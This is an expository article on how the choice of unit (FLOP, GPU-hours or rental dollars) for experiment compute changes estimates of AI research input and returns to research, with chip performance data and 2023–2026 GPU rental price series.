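# Units and Prices for Experiment Compute When It Is Combined with Researcher Labor

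## Why does the unit for compute matter?

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from larger computers and partly from better methods, meaning training procedures, model designs and data that get more out of the same hardware. Companies that look for better methods spend most of their money on employing researchers and testing their ideas on large numbers of AI chips. To judge how productive this research is, an economist has to compare the improvement in methods with the growth of the effort behind it. This requires combining labor and computing into a single number, called the research input index, R.

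Researchers are counted by headcount, but compute can be measured in several units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever its generation. Dollars measure what the company pays. These units can all describe the same machines doing the same work, but they grow at different rates because chips get faster and prices change. Two studies of the same lab can therefore get different values of R, and reach different conclusions about its research, only because one used FLOPs and the other used GPU-hours.

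### Experiment compute and its neighbors

Experiment compute is the computing a lab uses to test ideas and develop methods. It excludes the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases, and serving that model to customers. Final runs take a fairly small part of research budgets, though they get most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese firms that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The figures are rough, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The rest of R&D compute spending is not all for experiments in the strict sense, since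 it also covers generating synthetic data and training models that are never released.

A newer use of compute is running AI agents that do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running already trained models) per day at customer prices. This compute substitutes for researchers by doing the thinking and coding that precede a test, while experiment compute carries out the test. The word "compute" covers both uses, which causes some confusion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, it means the supply of AI labor, and the model leaves out experiments.

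Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use separate symbols for experiment compute (E), inference compute for research (K) and training compute (T). They found no data on how much labs spend on K. This gap is tolerable for historical data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI systems added nothing to research labor before 2025. They consider this assumption easy to defend up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Under it, two inputs are enough, human labor (L) and experiment compute (E).

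### Putting two inputs into one index

A production function gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Here the output is the research input index, so R = F(L, E). The output elasticity of compute, ε_E, is the percentage by which R rises when E rises by 1% and L stays the same. It is also compute's weight in the index.

The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function,

R = E^γ L^(1−γ),

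where γ lies between 0 and 1. The weight on compute is then γ, however much or little compute the lab has. A more flexible choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, CES for short:

R = (γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which governs how strongly a lab shifts from labor to compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Economists call the inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. In the CES case, the weight on compute is no longer fixed. If the inputs are complements, whichever becomes relatively scarce gains weight and eventually limits the whole index.

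In AI research, researcher labor and compute could plausibly be substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab with many good researchers and few chips can use thought in place of compute, by designing its experiments more carefully or by running small ones and choosing the large ones well. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and some tests need a great many chips.

Both functions have constant returns to scale, so doubling L and E together doubles R. Research may still have diminishing returns to total effort, since additional people often duplicate one another's work. R has no natural scale, and as Cunningham and colleagues note, any such diminishing returns can be modeled in the next step, where R produces discoveries.

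### Why spending reveals the weights

Nobody observes γ or ε_E directly. What outsiders can sometimes observe is spending, and with one assumption about behavior that is enough.

Suppose a lab has decided how much research input it wants and now looks for the cheapest way to get it. Whitfill and Wu separate this decision from the larger one about how much to spend on training, serving and research in the first place, so the lab only has to choose L and E. Let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. The lab minimizes wL + pE subject to F(L, E) reaching the target, which requires

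w = μ ∂R/∂L and p = μ ∂R/∂E,

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research input. In words, the last dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to salaries or to chips. If it did not, the lab could move money from one to the other and save.

Now multiply each condition by the quantity of its input and divide by total cost. The cost share of compute is

S_E = pE / (wL + pE) = (∂R/∂E)E / ((∂R/∂L)L + (∂R/∂E)E).

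With constant returns to scale, the last denominator equals R by Euler's theorem. The cost share of compute is then (∂R/∂E)(E/R), which is the definition of its output elasticity, ε_E. Labor's cost share likewise equals its output elasticity.

The growth of the index follows at once. Write g for a growth rate in logarithms, so that the growth rates of two quantities multiplied together simply add. Then

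g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E.

The growth rate of research input is the average of the growth rates of labor and compute, each weighted by its share of spending. Once AI agents do a substantial part of the work, this weighted average needs a third term, S_K g_K.

The rule depends on the assumption that labs minimize costs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when labs don't, cost shares carry some information because they reflect what the labs believe about the usefulness of each input. This argument applies better to a lab that misjudges an input's usefulness than to one that can't buy as much of the input as it wants. If chips are scarce and a company would rent more compute at the going price but can't find any, the last unit of compute is worth more to it than it costs, so the cost share understates compute's weight.

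The same two conditions also show what σ does to the shares over time. For the CES function, dividing one by the other gives

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant.

When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, the ratio of compute to labor rises by σ percent for each 1 percent fall in the relative price. Compute's share of the budget grows if σ exceeds 1, because the ratio rises faster than the relative price falls, and shrinks if σ is below 1. A researcher can safely apply one year's cost share to another year only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ equals 1.

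### Returns to research

Let A be software efficiency, defined so that A doubles when the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves. A standard model of innovation, which economists first used for whole economies, makes its growth depend on research input and on how far the field has already come:

g_A = A^(−β) R^λ.

The exponent λ captures how much additional simultaneous effort helps; it falls below 1 when researchers get in each other's way. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, these two forces must have been in balance, with λg_R equal to βg_A. Rearranged, that is

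r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

This ratio is the returns to research, meaning the percentage of software progress a lab got for each percent of additional research input. It can be computed from just two growth rates. This shortcut is exact when g_A is constant and approximate when g_A is nearly constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to fail if AI-driven research accelerates progress.

Many people care about r because it bears on whether progress will speed up. Suppose AI systems took over all the research, and research input then grew in proportion to software efficiency, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With R proportional to A, the equation makes g_A proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. When it is below 1, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns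 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* set out this threshold for software research, and Forethought, another research group, argued in 2025 that software alone could plausibly keep accelerating with hardware held fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast this might go. With the average of one set of published estimates and no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, though, and most have wide ranges, so a moderate change in measured g_R can move an estimate from one side to the other.

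Several estimates avoid the trouble with units by counting only people, using the number of authors who publish in a field, but this leaves out experiments. Epoch AI warned that if progress depends on experiments, and better software does not make them much cheaper, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu give exact conditions for when this happens. With a Cobb-Douglas index and a fixed stock of experiment compute, AI researchers can multiply only the labor part of R, so acceleration requires (1−γ)r, rather than r alone, to exceed 1. If labor and compute are substitutes, with σ above 1, acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1. If they are complements, fixed compute eventually caps R, and acceleration would need ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

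The growth and weight of compute help determine g_R, and through it the measured r. The weight also determines how much of r remains when labor grows but compute does not.

### What happens when the unit changes

Some changes of unit are harmless. Counting compute in trillions of FLOP instead of single FLOP divides every year's figure by the same constant, and a constant has no growth rate. Neither g_E nor g_R moves. (In a CES function the parameter γ has to be restated to match, but the growth of the index stays the same.)

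GPU-hours, FLOP and dollars differ by more than a constant. Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a training run contains both of the conversion factors. To get from FLOP to GPU-hours, they divide by the operations a chip performs in an hour, which depend on its top speed and on how much of that speed the workload actually uses. To get from GPU-hours to dollars, they multiply by the price of an hour. Both factors change from year to year. In growth rates this gives two identities:

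growth of FLOP = growth of GPU-hours + growth of FLOP per GPU-hour

growth of spending = growth of GPU-hours + growth of price per GPU-hour

They are true by definition. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a recent example of the hardware side. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped rose about 65%, and their combined computing power rose about 100%.

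Changing the unit for compute changes g_E but not the cost shares, because price per FLOP times FLOP equals price per GPU-hour times GPU-hours. Switching from GPU-hours to FLOP therefore adds S_E times the growth of FLOP per GPU-hour to g_R. Switching from GPU-hours to dollars adds S_E times the growth of the hourly price, unless the analyst first removes price changes with a deflator. Since r is g_A divided by g_R, the unit in which compute grows fastest gives the lowest estimate of returns. The estimates differ more when compute is a larger share of spending.

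The right unit depends on whether additional operations let researchers test more ideas. If a lab replaces every old chip with a new one and keeps the new ones just as busy, its GPU-hours stay the same, its FLOP rise, and its bill depends on how rental prices have changed. If the additional operations let its researchers test more ideas, research input has grown, and measuring compute in GPU-hours would leave out that growth and wrongly attribute the resulting progress to higher returns. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, a possibility on which Whitfill and Wu base a second model. In that case, the lab may need all the additional operations just to run as many experiments as it did the year before.

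## What do FLOP and GPU-hours count?

One formula converts GPU-hours into FLOP:

FLOP = chips × hours × peak FLOP/s × utilization,

with the hours converted to seconds. Chips times hours gives GPU-hours. Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second when nothing holds it up. Utilization is the fraction of this peak that a real workload reaches, and it is always below 1. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a sense of the magnitudes. A high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a whole year would perform about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest training run in its data took about 45,000 times as many.

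### One hour on three chips

The A100, the H100 and the B200 are successive generations of Nvidia's AI chips. They run faster when they use fewer bits to store each number. Dataku's blog post *NVIDIA B200 benchmarks inference economics changed* gives peak 8-bit speeds of 4,500 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 1,979 trillion for the H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its figure also applies to the H100. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a dataset of quarterly chip shipments, counts each A100 as 0.315 H100s, which works out to about 624 trillion operations per second.

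If each chip reaches 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 2.85 × 10^18 operations in an hour (1,979 trillion per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.4).

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Operations in one GPU-hour at 40% utilization | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 0.90 × 10^18 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 2.85 × 10^18 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 6.48 × 10^18 | 2.27 |

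A chip's name doesn't fully specify its speed. Dataku lists the H100 at 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, which matches a slower version that plugs into ordinary servers. The B200 looks three times as fast as that version.

A lab that replaced 1,000 A100s with 1,000 B200s would report the same GPU-hours as before, although its chips could do about seven times as much arithmetic. Real fleets change more gradually, but the effect is still large. According to Epoch AI's dataset, quarterly shipments of Google's TPUs rose 3.6-fold, from about 168,000 chips in the first quarter of 2023 to 609,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The combined computing power of each quarter's shipments rose 11.3-fold, because the newest model was almost seven times as powerful as the one that had dominated at the start. Counting only chips would therefore miss a roughly threefold increase in the average computing power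 per chip shipped.

### What peak speed leaves out

A correction based on FLOP depends on the number format. The 11.3-fold figure for TPUs is for 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same shipments grew only 6.7-fold. The figures differ because the newer TPUs run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas Google rates its older TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats. The H100 also runs twice as fast in 8-bit. A lab whose experiments need 16-bit precision gets no benefit from this extra speed.

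Utilization also varies. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked H100s training a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In 16-bit arithmetic, utilization rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December because of better software on the same hardware. In 8-bit arithmetic, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. At December's levels, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit made the chips about 46% faster, although it doubles their peak speed.

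The same benchmark shows that a fixed number of FLOP can take different numbers of GPU-hours, even on one type of chip. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for 300 billion tokens. That job needs about 260,000 H100-hours at January's 16-bit utilization and about 164,000 at December's.

The unit therefore determines whether this gain counts as software progress or research input. If a lab measures experiment compute in FLOP, better utilization raises measured research input because the same chips supply more FLOP. If the lab counts GPU-hours, experiment compute stays flat and the gain appears as higher software efficiency. Either unit is defensible if the analyst uses it for both experiment compute and software efficiency. An analyst who measures experiment compute in FLOP but software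 efficiency by the GPU-hours needed to train a given model counts the gain twice, in both g_A and g_R. Measuring experiment compute in GPU-hours and software efficiency by the FLOP needed omits the gain from both.

New hardware can also take a while to reach its specified performance. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that no one was yet running frontier-scale training on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the B200's generation, because of reliability problems and immature software. If a lab's compute is measured in peak FLOP/s, the full improvement is counted on the day the rack is switched on, even though some of the useful improvement arrives later, as engineers learn to use it.

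Memory speed limits some experiments, so more arithmetic capacity wouldn't speed them up. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory and perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 590 operations for every byte. When it generates text for a single user, it has to read each parameter from memory for every token and uses it for just two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Generating a few hundred texts at once helps, because each parameter is then read once for all of them. As long as memory speed is the limit, an H200, which reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, should do the job about 1.4 times as fast as an H100, even though both chips have the same peak FLOP/s.

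This matters for research because many experiments now use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a large number of attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating these attempts uses a chip in much the same way as serving a model to customers does.

The amount of memory can matter even more than its speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two racks running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In the best case, the newer GB300 rack was 2.83 times as fast, although its specifications for arithmetic and memory speed imply at most 1.5 times. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which allows the model to be divided among the chips in ways that do not fit on the older rack. This result is for one model, and a smaller model that fits comfortably on both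 racks should gain less.

Experiments that run on many chips also depend on the links between them, since the chips have to exchange intermediate results. A chip's quality therefore includes its arithmetic speed in the relevant format, the size and speed of its memory, and its connections to other chips. The value of each depends on the experiment, which makes it hard to build a price index that adjusts for quality. For running models, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed, memory, and communication between chips in an Inference Performance Index. There is no obvious equivalent for experiments, which range from tiny training runs to large reinforcement-learning jobs.

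### H100-equivalents

Labs own a mixture of chips, so analysts often restate a fleet as the number of H100s with the same computing power. They multiply the number of chips of each type by the ratio of that type's peak speed to the H100's, then add up the results. In Epoch AI's dataset, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67 and AMD's MI300X as 1.32. The total is a measure of capacity, and multiplying it by the hours the chips are in use gives a quantity of computing comparable with GPU-hours.

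For a fixed number format and utilization, H100-equivalent hours are FLOP divided by a constant, so both grow at the same rate. H100-equivalent hours also share the weaknesses of peak FLOP. The conversion assumes that every chip reaches the same fraction of its peak, and that three A100s can replace one H100 on any job. It also leaves out memory and networking. The H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100 despite its better memory, and so does the H800, a version Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

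Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed, yet Epoch AI's dataset prices it at $12,000, about half of the H100's $25,000. US export rules kept the H100 out of China, so part of that price reflects a lack of alternatives. But the H20 also has faster memory than the H100, which makes it much more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

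The choice of conversion will matter more if labs start to disclose their compute use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours and chip type of every workload, convert them to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios. Publishing the ratios would let outsiders challenge them, and a log by chip type would let auditors redo the conversion for a different kind of work. Dean and Larsen also want companies to report idle chips separately, including spares, chips that are down for repair and new racks not yet in service. An outsider who multiplies the number of chips in a fleet by the 8,760 hours in a year counts all of these as working.

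### How fast has capacity grown?

In late 2026 Epoch AI published two growth figures that look very different. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The chip sales data did not yet include Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had begun shipping. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, when the H100 arrived and companies rushed to buy it after the release of ChatGPT.

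The 2.5-fold figure covers new sales and measures arithmetic, while the 4.6-fold figure covers all chips sold to date and measures how well they run agents, using Li's performance index.

Chip sales and the accumulated stock of chips can grow at different rates for a while, even if every chip is identical. Suppose there is no stock at first, sales in the first year are 1 unit, and sales then grow 2.5-fold every year. The stock grows 3.5-fold in the second year, because sales of 2.5 are added to a stock of 1, then 2.8-fold in the third year and 2.6-fold in the fourth. After several years of steady growth, the stock grows at nearly the same rate as sales.

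Li's comparison makes it possible to check. Over the same year, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that figure covers the same accumulated stock as the 4.6, which the comparison implies, the gap splits into two factors:

4.6 / 2.5 = (2.6 / 2.5) × (4.6 / 2.6) = 1.04 × 1.77.

Moving from new sales to the accumulated stock accounts for a factor of only 1.04. The remaining factor of 1.77, about 94% of the gap in logarithms, comes from chip improvements that 8-bit speed does not measure. This split is approximate because the 2.5 is an average over more than two years and the 4.6 covers a single year, but only a large error would reverse it. It is also consistent with what Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) observe in *The Epoch Brief*, that improvements in running models can be much larger than improvements in FLOP/s.

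For a lab's experiments, the right growth rate could be close to either of Li's figures. A lab that mostly trains small models from scratch should see its useful compute grow roughly in line with arithmetic, while one that spends most of its experiment budget on reinforcement learning may get a good part of the additional 1.77. Since the mix of experiments has shifted over the past few years, a single measure may not suit even one lab for the whole period.

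### Estimating FLOP for experiments

Labs rarely publish how many FLOP their experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could help to resolve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including the allocation of compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. For earlier years and other labs, outsiders have to infer the number of FLOP from something they can observe.

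One option is to start from final training runs. Their FLOP are often possible to estimate from the size of a model and the amount of data, as in the GPT-3 example. If final runs take a share s of all R&D compute, then

other R&D compute = final-run compute × (1 − s) / s.

Epoch AI estimated this share for OpenAI in 2024, and Denain and Wu's 2026 follow-up looked at other companies. OpenAI's share of 9.6% gives a multiplier of about 9.4, while the higher shares at Z.ai and MiniMax give about 7.1 and 3.4. Applying OpenAI's multiplier to MiniMax would overstate its other R&D compute almost threefold. All three multipliers also somewhat overstate experiment compute, since not all of the remainder goes to experiments.

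These shares are also shares of spending. They equal shares of FLOP only if a dollar buys as many operations in an experiment as in a final run, and it may well buy fewer. Engineers tune a final run for weeks because a small gain in utilization saves millions of dollars, but few would do the same for a short experiment. If OpenAI's other R&D work reached half the utilization of its final runs on the same chips, final runs would make up about 18% of R&D FLOP, and the multiplier would fall from 9.4 to 4.7.

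A constant multiplier also makes estimated experiment compute grow exactly as fast as compute for final runs, so the estimates can't be used to tell whether labs have shifted toward experiments. Any regression that relies on FLOP inferred from training runs has this weakness.

Another option is to start from a lab's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years while its power capacity grew about 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

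Converting the size of a fleet into experiment FLOP requires an assumption at each step. OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly 245,000 H100-equivalents during 2024 if it grew evenly. Over a full year, that is about 2.1 billion H100-equivalent hours. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, those hours make about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for all purposes. If half of this went to experiments, OpenAI used about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for them. The 40% utilization and the half share are only illustrations. With 30% utilization and a 40% share for experiments, the answer falls by two fifths. An error that stays the same from year to year cancels out when calculating growth. But a change in allocation could distort the growth estimate, for example if a lab moved chips from research to serving customers after a popular release.

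When data on a leading lab are missing, using the growth of the world's chip stock instead would probably understate the lab's growth. The world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's dataset, while OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both grew faster than the industry in 2025.

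The remaining option is to divide spending by a price. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year. Converting spending to FLOP requires knowing how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Ignoring inflation in the spending figures, Anthropic's computing would then have grown about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold. The OpenAI figure is encouragingly close to the fourfold growth estimated from its chips, but both figures cover all of OpenAI's compute and do not isolate the part used for experiments.

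The 49% is an average for chip buyers, and a particular lab may pay quite different prices. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the dollars spent on them. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in late 2025. This is largely because Google pays to have its own chips made, while H100 buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A lab that rents TPUs from Google does not get them at Google's cost.

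Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as the B200's generation took over most new spending. Applying the 49% average to spending throughout the period would therefore overstate FLOP growth in 2023 and early 2024 and understate it afterward.

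## What does renting compute cost?

When company accounts show what a lab spends on renting chips, dividing that amount by the rental price gives its GPU-hours. Rental costs are also measured in dollars, like salaries, and they reflect some of the differences in memory and networking that a count of operations leaves out. But the same chip rents at very different prices depending on how much the customer commits to and for how long, and all of these prices change over time.

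### List, spot, contract and bulk prices

Most renters use either a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are giant general-purpose cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, while neoclouds are smaller companies that specialize in AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Both publish list prices for on-demand use, where the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. List prices are easy to collect, but they can stay flat even when demand changes a lot. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers change the on-demand price only occasionally and let the share of chips in use rise and fall instead.

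Spot capacity is capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. It usually costs less, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. (Traders also use "spot" more loosely, for any price without a long commitment.)

Renters privately negotiate contracts of about a year and often pay about a quarter of the total in advance. Smaller AI companies rent this way, and so do the largest buyers when they run short of compute. SemiAnalysis therefore regards the one-year price as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

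The big labs mostly rent in bulk. They dominate contracts of four to five years, which typically cover 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Of the four kinds of price, the bulk price is closest to what a frontier lab pays for most of its compute, but it is the hardest to observe because sellers usually disclose dollars per megawatt rather than per chip. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects such figures from company filings and presentations. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, which SemiAnalysis' numbers imply, they convert as follows.

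| Length of commitment | Contract | Million dollars per megawatt-year | Implied dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave's, signed in the third quarter of 2026 | about 40 | about 9.50 |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over 20 | over 4.80 |
| 5 years | Nvidia with IREN | 18.2–18.7 | 4.30–4.40 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale's average | 13.45 | 3.20 |
| 5 years | Microsoft with IREN | 9.7 | 2.30 |

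The last column is only a rough guide, since the contracts cover different chips and some companies measure megawatts differently. Cape Fear Advisors also point out that the buyers differ in creditworthiness and signed at different times. Still, the highest rate is about four times the lowest, and an outsider who priced a lab's long-term capacity at the short-term rate could badly overstate its bill.

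In 2026, though, labs also rented a lot of compute on short terms. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). They later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic reported in its own filing that its more expensive short-term compute cost $5.0 billion for one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If that was the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, about half of that spending went to short-term capacity.

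Even two bulk buyers from the same seller can pay very different rates. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.27 per GPU-hour while Google pays it about $11.46, though both buyers have the same right to end their contracts. Hardware probably explains some of the gap, because Anthropic's capacity has included about 50,000 H200s, an older GPU model.

### How the indices are built

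SemiAnalysis publishes two rental price series for the H100, using quite different methods. For the series on one-year contracts, the firm surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month, reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and checks it against completed deals, including a few it arranges itself.

The other is an hourly composite. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it reduces each provider's prices to a single figure every hour, then averages those figures, giving hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausibly large jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price if a new one is missing. It adds survey results on contracts gradually to avoid a sudden change in the index.

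Both series come from the same firm and cover the same chip, but they diverged when the market turned. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract rate rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. On-demand H100s had sold out by February. Providers have little reason to change a list price when they have nothing left to rent, and this probably held the composite down.

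Ornn, a marketplace for trading compute, avoids the problem by basing its index only on completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). But a few unusual deals can move such an index a lot when trading is thin.

Rules meant to catch errors in a price index can also exclude real price changes. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method based on list prices, temporarily drops any provider whose average price moves by more than 33% between consecutive hourly readings. A provider that really raised its price by 40% overnight would be left out until its price came within 30% of the panel's median.

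EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed neocloud transactions at $2.74 per GPU-hour on October 16, 2026. The median advertised on-demand rate for that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% higher. EconoTimes warned against comparing the two directly because they use different data and time windows. The choice between them affects estimates of a lab's GPU-hours, since dividing the same spending by the advertised rate instead of the transaction price gives 22% fewer hours.

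### The fall and the rise

SemiAnalysis' figures for the H100 go back to 2023.

| Period | One-year contract, 25th–75th percentile | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
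| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the one-year range fell 43% and the composite fell 57%. Providers had plenty of H100s and competed to keep them rented. Most people in the market expected rents to fall further once Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, arrived in large numbers.

One-year rents stopped falling in late 2025 and climbed steeply from January. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models that companies run on rented chips. Supply also tightened. Memory had become several times more expensive within a year, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped planned deployments. Labs also renewed their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

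The increases continued through the summer. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its chips in July. According to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), Ornn's H100 reading was $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The H200 was at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75. No single reading should be given too much weight, because the indexes differ. The transaction index that was at $2.74 in mid-October had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been near $2.62 in mid-September, a fifth below Ornn's figure from nine days earlier.

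Nebius then announced another price increase, of 17% to 21% for selected Nvidia chips from October 1, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The list price rose from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100, from $4.50 to $5.40 for an H200, from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Nebius had raised on-demand prices by 29% on average in May, according to 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*.

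By late November, rental prices for newer chips had fallen from their peaks. Ornn's B200 index peaked on November 8 and its H200 index on November 11. On November 23, they stood at $9.07 and $6.53, down 9% and 16%, according to a Chinese news report carried by SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The report also says SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, and offered the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to renew for about $5 an hour, with delivery in early 2027.

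It isn't clear that this was a second turning point. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 on November 28, the H200 at $6.88 and the H100 at $2.95, all higher than a week earlier. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the same day that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive. He also said that SpaceX's average rent was rising. Musk has an interest as the seller, but if prices are splitting this way, an index made up mostly of small rentals could fall while a lab's cost of large experiments rises.

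### What this does to measured compute

Suppose a lab paid the middle of the one-year range for H100s and doubled its spending between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The rent fell from $2.80 to $1.95 over that year, so the lab's GPU-hours grew almost 2.9-fold. If it doubled its spending again between October 2025 and March 2026, when the rent rose from $1.70 to $2.35, its GPU-hours would have grown only 1.45-fold. Spending growth that isn't adjusted for changes in rent understates growth in GPU-hours when rents fall and overstates it when they rise.

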